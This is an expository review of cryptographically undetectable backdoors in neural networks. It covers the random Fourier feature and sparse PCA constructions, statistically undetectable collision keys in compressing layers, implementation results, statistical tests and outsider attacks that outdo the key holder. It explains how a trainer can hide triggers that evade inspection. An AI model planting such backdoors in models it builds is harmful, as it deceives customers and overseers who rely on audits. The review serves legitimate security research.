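# How far undetectable backdoor constructions reach toward realistically trained neural networks

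## What an undetectable backdoor is and what its proof assumes

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden property that lets someone who knows a secret change the model's output at will. For years researchers studied backdoors in neural networks almost entirely by experiment, publishing attacks, then defences that caught them, then stealthier attacks. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, for some kinds of model, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The models in their strongest proofs are far simpler than the networks in commercial use, and several groups have since tried to extend the result to more realistic ones.

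A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training usually begins with random weights. The standard procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly measures the network's error on example data, calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly. A customer then receives the trained weights and the architecture, which is the layout of the layers.

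*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but this check covers typical applicants and misses inputs that rarely occur. Snoogle could therefore build the classifier so that a tiny change to any refused application, such as in the least significant digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. It could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The change is the trigger, and the secret Snoogle uses to compute it for each applicant is the key.

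Even a neural network that nobody has tampered with can misclassify slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples, and anyone can search for them. A backdoor is supposed to give its owner a reliable way to change the network's classification of any input, and nobody should be able to use it without the key.

### The 2022 definition

The definition involves three algorithms. Train, the honest training procedure, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1. The dishonest vendor instead runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′, within a fixed small distance of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). In the bank's case, h̃ is the delivered loan classifier and Activate is the profile-cleaning service.

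Undetectability is a condition on Train and Backdoor together. Imagine a referee who tosses a coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and hands the resulting model to a distinguisher, an algorithm that has to guess how the coin fell. The distinguisher may know exactly how both procedures work; it lacks only the key. Its distinguishing advantage is

|Pr[it answers "backdoored" on h̃] − Pr[it answers "backdoored" on h]|,

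which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a distinguisher that is always right. One that guesses the coin correctly 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The backdoor is undetectable if every distinguisher that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a "security parameter" that grows with the size of the model and its inputs. The guarantee is thus about what happens as models grow, and it does not by itself give a number of computer-hours for a network of a particular size.

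Because measuring accuracy is an efficient test, this condition implies that Backdoor must produce accurate classifiers if Train does, and that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The condition also affects robustness. Suppose a future training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor existed for that method, a vendor could deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient inspection could distinguish it from the robust one.

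### What the tester may see, and how small an advantage must be

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the distinguisher fails when it can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, since it requires the distinguisher to fail even when it can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier by building in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the key holder can produce, but someone who reads the weights may find that check. Their white-box constructions hide the key in the random numbers of a much more restricted kind of model.

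Both notions assume a tester with limited computing power. A statistically undetectable backdoor also evades testers with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) defines this property using the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, which equals the largest advantage any test can achieve in telling them apart. An unlimited tester could find the key by trying every possibility, but honest models in this construction also contain such keys, so finding one does not show that the vendor planted a backdoor.

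Papers differ in how small the advantage must be. Cryptographers call an advantage negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on). An advantage that only tends to zero, written o(1), can shrink much more slowly. Bogdanov and colleagues say theirs is of this slower kind. They plant the backdoor in a first layer that compresses n inputs to m numbers through a matrix of Gaussian (bell-curve) random weights, and planting it makes the sum of the squared weights slightly too small. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that sum should average 1,000,000, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100, while the sum varies by about 1,400 from one honest model to the next. A tester with one model therefore learns almost nothing, but one who could average over a few thousand models from the same dishonest vendor would see the shift. In general their advantage is of order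 √(m/n), and they prove that no test does better by more than a logarithmic factor. Averaging over any polynomial number of models would not help if the advantage were negligible.

The white-box backdoors that rest on sparse PCA detection, one of the hard problems described below, also do not meet the stricter standard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines undetectability with an o(1) advantage. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sparse PCA construction in the 2022 paper also achieves only an o(1) advantage, although that paper's own definition requires a negligible one. The difference may not matter much to a customer who buys a single model, but it could matter to a platform that screens thousands of uploads from one source.

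### Properties that undetectability does not bring with it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) separates detecting a backdoor from other goals a defender might have, such as producing a single working trigger, reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and removing the behaviour without understanding it. Success or failure at one of these goals need not imply the same result for the others.

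A backdoor is unelicitable if nobody without the key can efficiently find a trigger. The signature backdoor has this property even when it is detected. An auditor may find the signature check in the weights and know for certain that the model is compromised, yet still be unable to produce a trigger. Eggen and colleagues similarly describe a 2024 construction for language models by Andis Draguns and others as unelicitable even to someone who has the weights, though not fully white-box undetectable.

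A backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner little that others lack. If outsiders could find working triggers in backdoored models but not in clean ones, their search would detect the backdoor, so undetectability rules this out. But clean models may be just as easy to fool. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore introduced backdoor strength, which compares what the key holder can do with what the best efficient attacker can do without the key. Their own backdoor produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. If the key always yields pairs whose outputs differ by at most δ₀, and no efficient attacker without it can get the difference down to δ₁, the strength is δ₁/δ₀. The backdoor is useful only if this ratio exceeds 1. In their construction, it grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

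By their account, the best-known white-box backdoor of 2022, based on Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), has a strength below 1, meaning that an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. It seems to conflict with the 2022 paper, which presented its triggers as far smaller than natural adversarial examples, at roughly d^ε for a small ε against √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. But the √d figure comes from a general geometric result that adversarial examples exist at least that close, which does not rule out closer ones in a particular classifier.

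A backdoor is persistent if it survives later changes to the network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite any network, adding one layer and increasing its size by a constant factor, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This makes any backdoor already in the network persistent but does not hide it. They left the persistence of their white-box backdoors as an open question. They also call a backdoor non-replicable if someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. The signature backdoor is non-replicable, but the CLWE backdoor is not, because its trigger adds the key to the input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is applied can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

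### Why a proof needs a clean reference distribution

The referee's game compares two random procedures, so undetectability is not a property of any single list of weights. A proof therefore has to specify a clean reference distribution, which is the probability distribution over clean models from which the backdoored model must be indistinguishable. This is easy for random-feature models, because the honest algorithm draws the first layer from a Gaussian and never changes it, so the distribution of a clean first layer is known exactly.

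The weights of an ordinarily trained network depend on the data, the random starting point and millions of small correlated updates. Eggen and colleagues say that an analytical description of the resulting distribution "remains an open problem". Running the training procedure produces samples from the distribution, but samples are not enough to prove that some edit to the finished weights leaves the distribution looking the same.

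Both the 2022 paper and Bogdanov and colleagues get around the difficulty by having the attacker tamper only with a random component whose distribution is known, and then train honestly. If a test could tell the finished models apart, one could detect tampering in the component itself by running the honest training with it and applying the test to the result. The tampering therefore remains undetectable after any amount of training, however complicated. The backdoor itself may not survive training, because gradient descent may change the tampered weights until the key no longer works, so these constructions keep the random layer frozen.

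Others choose the reference distribution to suit the proof. Choudhary and colleagues start from one pretrained classifier and add Gaussian noise to some of its weights. They argue that, under a condition on how confidently the original classifies, every noisy copy computes the same function as the original, so a sound detector, meaning one that never rejects a harmless model, must pass them all. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer follow a natural distribution of trained weights. Choudhary's argument does defeat sound detectors, but a buyer who expects ordinary weights can still refuse noisy ones. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) goes further, proving its result for training pipelines whose honest version already ends by scrambling the model.

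### What the proofs assume

All the constructions assume some control over training or the finished weights, though sometimes very little is enough. In the 2022 random-feature models, the attacker tampers only with the random number generator. A client with a mathematical proof that the right algorithm ran on the right data would still be exposed unless the proof also covered the randomness. Control over labels alone is not enough. Kaneko argues that if an ordinary training procedure can learn a secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore cannot be planted through labels alone. This argument assumes the defender has collected enough triggered examples, which may be the harder part in practice.

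The proofs also assume a particular architecture and a particular weight distribution, for the reasons just given.

Each computational guarantee depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved conjecture that no efficient algorithm solves some problem. The proofs are reductions, which show that an efficient test for the backdoor would yield an efficient solution to that problem. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) states that no statistical defence can work against such constructions "unless the underlying hardness assumption is false". The statistically undetectable backdoor also needs such an assumption, but for its strength rather than its undetectability.

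Four problems or tools recur:

- Learning With Errors (LWE) is the task of recovering a secret list of whole numbers s from many equations b ≈ ⟨a, s⟩ (mod q), where each a is random and public and a small random error spoils each b. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination solves it quickly.
- CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced, moves the problem to Gaussian noise. Each sample is a random point y with a number z, the fractional part of γ⟨y, w⟩ plus a small error, where w is a secret direction and γ sets how tightly the pattern repeats; the task is to tell such samples from ones in which z is pure chance. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) ties its difficulty to that of LWE.
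- Sparse PCA detection is the task of telling Gaussian noise from noise with extra variance along one secret direction that has few nonzero entries. Its presumed difficulty rests on the planted clique conjecture, about spotting a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour it started from. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build it from four hardness assumptions, LWE among them, though Bogdanov and colleagues judge the backdoors that use it far from practical.

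## Case 1: hidden directions in random Fourier features

The strongest guarantee in the 2022 paper concerns classifiers that use random Fourier features, a method Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a fast substitute for kernel methods. A kernel method classifies a new input by measuring its similarity to the training examples, which is slow when there are many of them. Rahimi and Recht instead pass every input through a fixed set of random waves, each of which gives one number, called a feature. Nearby inputs get similar features. A linear classifier trained on these features performs nearly as well as the kernel method.

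For an input x with d coordinates, the classifier is

h(x) = sign( w · cos(2π(Gx + b)) ).

Here each row g of the m × d matrix G consists of d independent draws from a standard Gaussian, b is a vector of m random phases between 0 and 1, and the cosine acts on each of the m entries separately. The trainer draws G and b once, then adjusts only w, the vector of weights that combines the m features into a single score. The sign of the score is the answer. The model is therefore a neural network with a fixed random hidden layer and a trained output layer.

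### How the key works

Each feature is a cosine of ⟨g, x⟩ + b with period 1, so adding a half-integer to ⟨g, x⟩ reverses the feature's sign. The attacker chooses a secret key s, then draws each row g of G so that ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 2.5. Adding s to any input then approximately reverses the sign of every feature.

Take one feature for which ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.10, a tenth of a turn. Its value is cos(36°) ≈ 0.81. Suppose that for this row ⟨g, s⟩ = 3.502. For the altered input x + s the total becomes 3.602. The three whole turns change nothing, and cos(0.602 × 360°) ≈ −0.80. In general, if ⟨g, s⟩ = j + ½ + e for a whole number j and a small error e, then

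cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + e)),

which is nearly the original feature with its sign reversed. Since this happens to all m features, the score changes sign too, whatever w is. The attacker can train w with the honest algorithm on the honest data.

The key has k nonzero entries in randomly chosen positions, and its length is 2√k. The attacker draws ordinary Gaussian numbers for the columns outside those positions. For the other k columns, the simplest procedure is to draw k Gaussian numbers, compute their product with the key, and discard the draw unless the product is near a half-integer. With k = 10, the key has length 6.3, and the surviving rows lie in thin parallel layers about 0.16 apart along its direction. Layers near the centre contain more rows than those further out, so together they follow a bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".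 Along almost any other direction, the layers overlap and the distribution looks like an ordinary Gaussian.

If the products instead lie near whole numbers, adding the key leaves every feature unchanged, so two inputs that are far apart get the same output. Choi and Wu (2026) describe this variant of the attack in *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from a course that Vaikuntanathan taught at MIT.

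### What the proof covers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the attack works for any data distribution, and that the attacker can make the key as sparse as k = d^(1/c) for any constant c. For a small colour image with 3,072 input numbers, c = 2 would give a trigger that changes about 55 of them, with a total length of about 15. The proof that the answer flips also requires that no valid input has a score too close to zero, because otherwise the small errors e could add up to more than the score. For inputs very near the boundary, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the attacker use ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples.

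The backdoor is undetectable if CLWE is hard, and CLWE is hard if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions. Under this assumption, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. A client who supplied the random numbers would prevent the attack.

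The construction's security depends on k. The other d − k columns are pure noise, which anyone could append to a smaller problem, so the proof guarantees only that detection is as hard as CLWE in k dimensions. In the image example, k is 55, while d is 3,072. An attacker who wants a sparser, shorter trigger has to rely on a smaller CLWE problem.

Earlier backdoor defences often looked for a direction in which the data or the network's activations had unusual variance. They fail here because the layers leave the mean and variance along the key almost identical to those in an honest table. Before there was a proof from lattice problems, researchers had already shown that a broad family of algorithms, those that use only averages over the samples, could not efficiently solve closely related problems.

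### The implementations

Two published implementations show that the trigger works in ordinary code. Van Harskamp's master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), trained classifiers to decide whether points lie inside or outside a circle. Over ten runs, the clean classifier averaged 99.36% accuracy and the backdoored one 99.31%. Adding the key to the inputs cut the backdoored classifier's accuracy to 6.62%, while adding random noise cut it to 50.19%. The experiment tested the trigger but not the hiding, because the inputs had only two coordinates and anyone who plotted the rows of G could have seen the layers.

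In September 2026 Michael Collins and colleagues published a fuller test, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, which uses only the Python libraries numpy and scipy. Their main model had 64 input dimensions, 1,200 features, a key with 10 nonzero entries and 6,000 training examples. Its accuracy was 68.8%, against 68.4% for a clean model on the same data. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of its predictions, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance.

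The theorem guarantees nearly certain flips, and Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to one parameter, the tolerance for how far the products may stray from the half-integers. Their program set it to k^(−1), or 0.1, which is 36 degrees of a turn. Over 1,200 features, errors of that size can outweigh the score of an input near the boundary. In a rerun, the real key flipped 0.828 of predictions at this setting and 0.998 when they tightened the tolerance to k^(−3), or 0.001. The fake key stayed at chance. They remark that the 2022 proof does not carefully justify how tight the tolerance must be, although an attacker can always make it tight enough.

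Tightening it has two drawbacks. First, if the attacker draws rows at random and discards the bad ones, about one draw in five survives at the looser setting but only one in 500 at the tighter one. Collins and colleagues avoided this by deriving a formula that generates suitable rows directly. Second, the security argument needs a stronger assumption. Thinner layers mean less noise in the underlying CLWE problem, so the known reduction relies on the hardness of lattice problems that require only a rougher approximation, and those are easier to solve.

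### What the statistical tests can show

Collins and colleagues compared backdoored and clean models with six tests. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a detection.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the entries of G follow a standard Gaussian | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | Whether they have a Gaussian shape | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Whether G has unusual variance in any direction | No outliers |
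| Score distribution | Scores before the classifier takes their sign | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | How often the model gives each answer | p = 0.737 |
| Margin shape | The spread of the model's confidence, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

None of the six tests detected the backdoor, even at the tighter tolerance. The group also varied the number of inputs from 64 to 128 and the number of key entries from 5 to 40. A weight test and an output test found no backdoor at any of the ten settings.

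These results provide little evidence about whether detection is hard. The construction is designed to preserve the kind of summary that the three weight tests measure, and it would do so even at sizes where searching for the hidden direction is easy, but none of the tests searches for it. The same paper checked its program by projecting rows onto the key's direction, and the values closely matched the layered distribution, so the pattern is easy to see for someone who knows the direction. The hardness conjecture concerns testers who are not given the direction, and evidence about them would have to come from attacks designed to detect the backdoor without it.

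The same tests also found no significant differences between two clean models. This was taken as reassurance that the tests were not too weak, but the comparison only checks for false alarms, because two clean models come from the same distribution and a good test should find no difference between them. Measuring the tests' power to detect a backdoor would require a model with a known, detectable one.

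They are more cautious about the parameter sizes, which they say they chose for convenience, without checking them against any known threshold of hardness. They compare the problem to factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers. They write that nothing in the results shows their parameter values are cryptographically meaningful. A key with 10 nonzero entries corresponds to CLWE in 10 dimensions. They also expected detection to become easier as the key filled more of the input, whereas the guarantee in the 2022 proof strengthens as k grows.

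The experiment does show that someone with ordinary programming skill can plant the backdoor without cryptographic software. Work on real data has also begun. The code repository *CryptoBackdoor*, which accompanies a paper accepted at the KDD 2026 conference, includes programs for the CIFAR-10 image collection and the Covertype dataset.

### Stronger attacks without the key

The backdoor may not be worth having even at sizes where nobody could detect it, because, as Christ and Gunn observed, an outsider can efficiently outdo the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues report this observation without a derivation, but the formula for the classifier shows how this happens.

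When an input moves by a random step of length r, the correlation between a feature's old and new values, taken across the random rows of G, is exp(−2π²r²). That is 0.82 for a step of length 0.1 and only 0.007 for a step of length 0.5, so after the longer step the classifier's answer is close to a coin toss. An outsider with a copy of the model can try random steps of length 0.5 until the answer changes, which should take about two attempts. The 10-entry key has length 6.3, more than twelve times as long. The outsider does not need to alter many coordinates either, because the same formula applies to a step along a single coordinate. Someone who uses the weights to choose the direction can usually change the answer with an even smaller step.

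The fake keys in both implementations support this. A fake key that flips 49% of predictions is already a useful attack for anyone who can check the result and try another key. The fake-key results were reported as evidence that the backdoor responds only to its own key, but they show only that no fake key flips nearly all predictions.

A shorter key would not solve the problem. In an honest table, the product ⟨g, s⟩ has a standard deviation equal to the length of s. If s had length 0.1, a product near ½ would be five standard deviations from the average, and a table full of such rows would not look like Gaussian noise. For the table to look Gaussian, the products must spread over several half-integers, which requires a key of length around 1 or more. At that length, a random step also scrambles the features. The hardness theorem assumes a length of at least 2√k, which is never below 2.

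This removes much of the motive for the attack. Snoogle, the vendor in the loan example, has the weights, so it could train an honest classifier and compute a smaller change for each applicant, leaving no backdoor to find. The key is still somewhat convenient because one fixed change works for almost every input, the holder can apply it without access to the model, and the classifier gives the opposite answer with about the same confidence as before. But a fixed change is easy to copy, and Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps input records might notice the same difference recurring across unrelated applications.

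The observation also weakens the 2022 paper's warning that a backdoored classifier could pass for a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples, and their theorem lets the trainer choose w by a method that certifies robustness. But the scrambling comes from G and happens for essentially any w, so even an honest classifier of this kind is not robust at the distance the key covers.

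### The distance from learned features

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept, because people usually start from random weights and train all the layers. An ordinary image classifier learns its features from the pictures, whereas a random Fourier classifier uses waves that its trainer drew without looking at the data, and learns only how to combine them.

The attack depends on G staying untrained, because the proof needs G's known random distribution. Training G could also break the backdoor by moving its rows only slightly. With a key of length 6.3, moving a row by 0.04 along the key's direction shifts the row's product with the key by about 0.25. The product is then no longer a half-integer, so adding the key to an input no longer reverses that feature.

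The construction also depends on the cosine, which changes sign when its input shifts by half a period. Most modern networks instead use functions that do not repeat, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The 2022 paper gives a separate construction for a network with one random ReLU layer. The honest algorithm averages the layer's outputs and learns only the threshold that separates the two classes. The attacker gives the random rows extra variance along a sparse secret direction, and adding a large multiple of that direction to an input raises the average. This backdoor is undetectable if sparse PCA detection is computationally hard, an assumption that replaces the hardness of CLWE.

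When van Harskamp tried this on the circle task, the clean network had an accuracy of only 54.62% and the backdoored one 52.83%. The trigger lowered accuracy to 45.30%, but random noise lowered it further, to 43.38%. Van Harskamp describes the model as close to unusable in practice and concludes that its poor accuracy makes it difficult to show how effective the backdoor is.

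## Case 2: deep networks with a frozen random first layer

The random Fourier construction covers networks with one hidden layer, and an outsider can do better than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) address both weaknesses. Their networks can have many trained layers, and under standard lattice assumptions, no outsider can efficiently match the key holder once the first layer compresses its input strongly enough. However, the key gives a different kind of control, letting its holder turn any input into a different one that gets almost the same output.

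The network computes

F(x) = g(Ax).

The input x is a list of n whole numbers from a limited range, such as the grey levels of an image's pixels. A is an m × n matrix of standard Gaussian numbers, with m smaller than n, so the first layer compresses n numbers into m. The trainer draws A once and never changes it. The trainer may train the later layers, together written as the function g, in any way that neither stretches nor shrinks distances much. Formally, for some positive numbers α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) must always be between α and β times the distance between u and v. Such a function is called bi-Lipschitz, and the ratio β/α is its distortion.

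### How the key works

The key z is a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1. In an honest matrix, the product of a row with z is Gaussian with standard deviation √n, which is 28 for an image of 784 pixels. The attacker picks a small number κ and, for each row, draws a target b from the part of that Gaussian between −κ√n and κ√n. The attacker draws the row at random from those whose product with z is b. The row is still Gaussian noise in every direction perpendicular to z.

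Adding the key z to any input x barely changes the first layer's output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is close to zero. For example, if a row of A is (0.9, 0.2, 1.1, 0.4) and z is (1, −1, −1, 1), their product is 0.9 − 0.2 − 1.1 + 0.4 = 0. The row's product with the input (10, 20, 30, 40) is 62, and it is still 62 when adding the key changes the input to (11, 19, 29, 41). If Az is not exactly zero, the later layers can magnify the small difference by a factor of at most β.

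The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range because a compressing matrix always maps some directions to zero, and anyone can calculate one with linear algebra. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, an outsider could move along such a direction and get a perfect collision. The problem becomes hard only when both restrictions apply. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither is enough alone. An outsider could shrink the direction to fit the limited range if fractions were allowed, or enlarge it until rounding to whole numbers hardly mattered if the range were unlimited.

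### Collisions and forced labels

In the loan example, the trigger turned a refusal into an approval. A collision key cannot do that, because a refused application stays refused after the key is added. It could only help someone change an input without changing the network's response, for example to keep an altered file from setting off an alarm.

Researchers had studied this kind of error before anyone planted it deliberately. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as a change that alters the input's true class while the network's output stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against the more familiar attacks, in which a tiny change to the input changes the network's output, made models more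 vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues use the same term, but their formal definition requires only that the two inputs differ, even if their true classes are the same. This matters for images. Changing each grey level by one is invisible, and a good network should return nearly the same output. Adding a large multiple of the key creates visible noise, but a picture of a boot remains recognizable as one. The key might do more harm where each number has its own meaning, such as a form containing small counts, because changing every count describes a different person. Even there, the attacker cannot choose which entries rise and which fall, because the proof of undetectability requires z to be random. A single before-and-after pair also reveals the key, as in the random Fourier case.

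The key has a legitimate use as proof of ownership. If a developer reveals z, anyone can check with just two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an all-zero input. No one else could efficiently produce such a z. To avoid giving the key away, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol for proving that one knows a secret without revealing it.

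### Why honest networks already contain collisions

The construction is statistically undetectable because lists like z also exist for honest matrices. There are 2^n lists of n signs, or about 10^236 when n = 784. For any one list, the chance that its products with all m rows fall between −κ√n and κ√n is about (0.8κ)^m when κ is small. The expected number of suitable lists for an honest matrix is therefore about 2^n(0.8κ)^m, which exceeds 1 when κ is above about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). If n is ten times m, an honest matrix has lists for which every product is roughly 800 times smaller than usual.

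The attacker's procedure does not reproduce the honest distribution exactly. It oversamples matrices that contain many suitable lists, since each list is another way to arrive at the same matrix. The procedure produces a matrix with probability proportional to its honest probability times the number of suitable lists in it. If all honest matrices contained the same number, the two distributions would be identical. Some cryptographic hash functions have this regularity because of their algebraic structure, but multiplication over the real numbers does not. Most of the proof therefore shows that the number of suitable lists varies little between honest matrices when m is much smaller than n.

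Finding one of these lists is much harder than showing that they exist. A simple method goes through the columns of A one at a time and gives each the sign that keeps the running total shortest. Methods of this kind reach a κ of about √(m/n). When n is ten times m, that is 0.32, whereas lists with κ near 0.001 exist. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm that did much better would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

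Bogdanov and colleagues conclude more broadly that random compressing matrices, a natural building block of machine learning, are a source of cryptographic hardness. Engineers have long used these matrices because they approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Cryptographers usually obtain hardness instead from exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, and small changes to those structures can destroy security.

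The evidence for this conclusion is good when the layer has far more inputs than outputs. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof requires the number of inputs to grow as a power of the number of outputs, and they leave open the case where the ratio stays constant. For layers with binary inputs and outputs, *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) finds that the difficulty depends on both the activation function (the nonlinear step after the multiplication) and the ratio m/n, with a middle range still unresolved. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) proposes hash functions based on layers with a square-wave activation, which ordinary networks do not use, and leaves more complex architectures to future work.

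### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 7 in the paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, states that an attacker can modify any efficient training algorithm for these networks so that it also returns a key, with two guarantees:

- The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.
- The backdoor strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D), where D is the distortion of the later layers. This part depends on the lattice assumptions.

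The lattice assumptions are about honest matrices, but an outsider would be searching for collisions in a backdoored one. The proof therefore relies on the two distributions being similar. An algorithm that found collisions in 1% of backdoored matrices would also find them in at least about 0.01% of honest ones, which would still violate the assumption.

Depth affects only D. In *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) says there is "no hard depth constraint". Each extra layer still weakens the guarantee. The proof uses the leaky ReLU, an activation that keeps positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope s. For d layers, the bound on D is γ^(d−1)/s^d, where γ limits how unevenly any one weight matrix stretches different directions. With the common setting s = 0.01, each extra layer lowers the guaranteed strength by a factor of at least 100.

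Strong compression can outweigh this loss. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. If the first layer reduced them to 388, √(m/n) would be about 0.05 and 2^(n/m)/√(nm) would be about 10^113. Twenty layers with a slope of 0.01 would reduce the second quantity to 10^73 if the weight matrices stretched all directions equally. It is much less clear that a network could recognise photographs well from 388 random mixtures of their pixels.

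### The bounds at the size of the demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network with n = 784 and m = 256. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the total variation distance is √(256/784) ≈ 0.57, which would allow a test to do much better than guessing. The strength formula gives

2^(784/256) / √(784 × 256) ≈ 8.4/448 ≈ 0.02

before any loss in the later layers. Since this is below 1, the theorem guarantees little at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates of the distance for concrete parameters to future work.

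A tester can distinguish backdoored matrices from honest ones with some success here just by summing the squared weights. The key lowers the sum by about 256 on average, and the standard deviation of the sum across honest matrices is about 630, so the distinguishing advantage is about 0.16.

A better proof would not remove the low strength. By the counting formula, honest matrices of this size almost never contain a list of signs whose 256 products all lie much below 4. A statistically undetectable key must therefore move the first layer's output by about 40. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves the output by only about 16, so anyone can produce a closer collision than the key holder can.

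An outsider can also do better than the undetectable key when the change in output is divided by the change in input, an alternative measure that Bogdanov and colleagues mention. This measure may seem fairer, because the outsider's two images in the previous comparison are almost identical. Using a method from the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, the outsider calculates a direction that A maps to zero, scales it up, and rounds the entries to whole numbers. At this size, the rounding moves the first layer's output by about 130, even if typical pixels change by 20 grey levels. The undetectable key, scaled up to change every pixel by 20 levels, would move it by about 800.

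Keys with a wider range of entries might work better. If pixels may change by up to 127 levels, then for honest matrices of this size there should be changes that the first layer shrinks to a few hundred-millionths of their usual effect, while known algorithms can only find changes that it shrinks to a few thousandths. The published construction plants only keys with entries of +1 and −1, so it does not use this gap.

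### The experiments

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Bogdanov and colleagues trained the network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar pictures, and added a penalty that kept the later weight matrices from stretching some directions much more than others. A linear classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, against at most about 84% for purely linear models, so the network still learned something useful under these constraints.

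To make the change visible, they added a scaled-up copy of the key to the pictures. They first had to reduce the contrast to keep every pixel in range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In the embedding, a picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its altered version than to a picture of another boot. Random noise of the same size would have been a more informative comparison, because a network that tolerates noise should also place a noisy boot near the original.

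A separate experiment tested how well outsiders can search for collisions in a single layer. With n = 100, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key with κ of about 10^(−9) and ran three search algorithms. The first changes only the input whose column in A is shortest. The greedy method chooses signs one column at a time, and the rounding method starts from a direction that A maps to zero. The table gives the length of Az for each result, apparently divided by √n and by the length of z. Its last column gives the counting formula's estimate, on the same scale, for the best list of signs in an honest matrix.

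| m | Planted key | Shortest column | Greedy signs | Rounding | Best in an honest matrix (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

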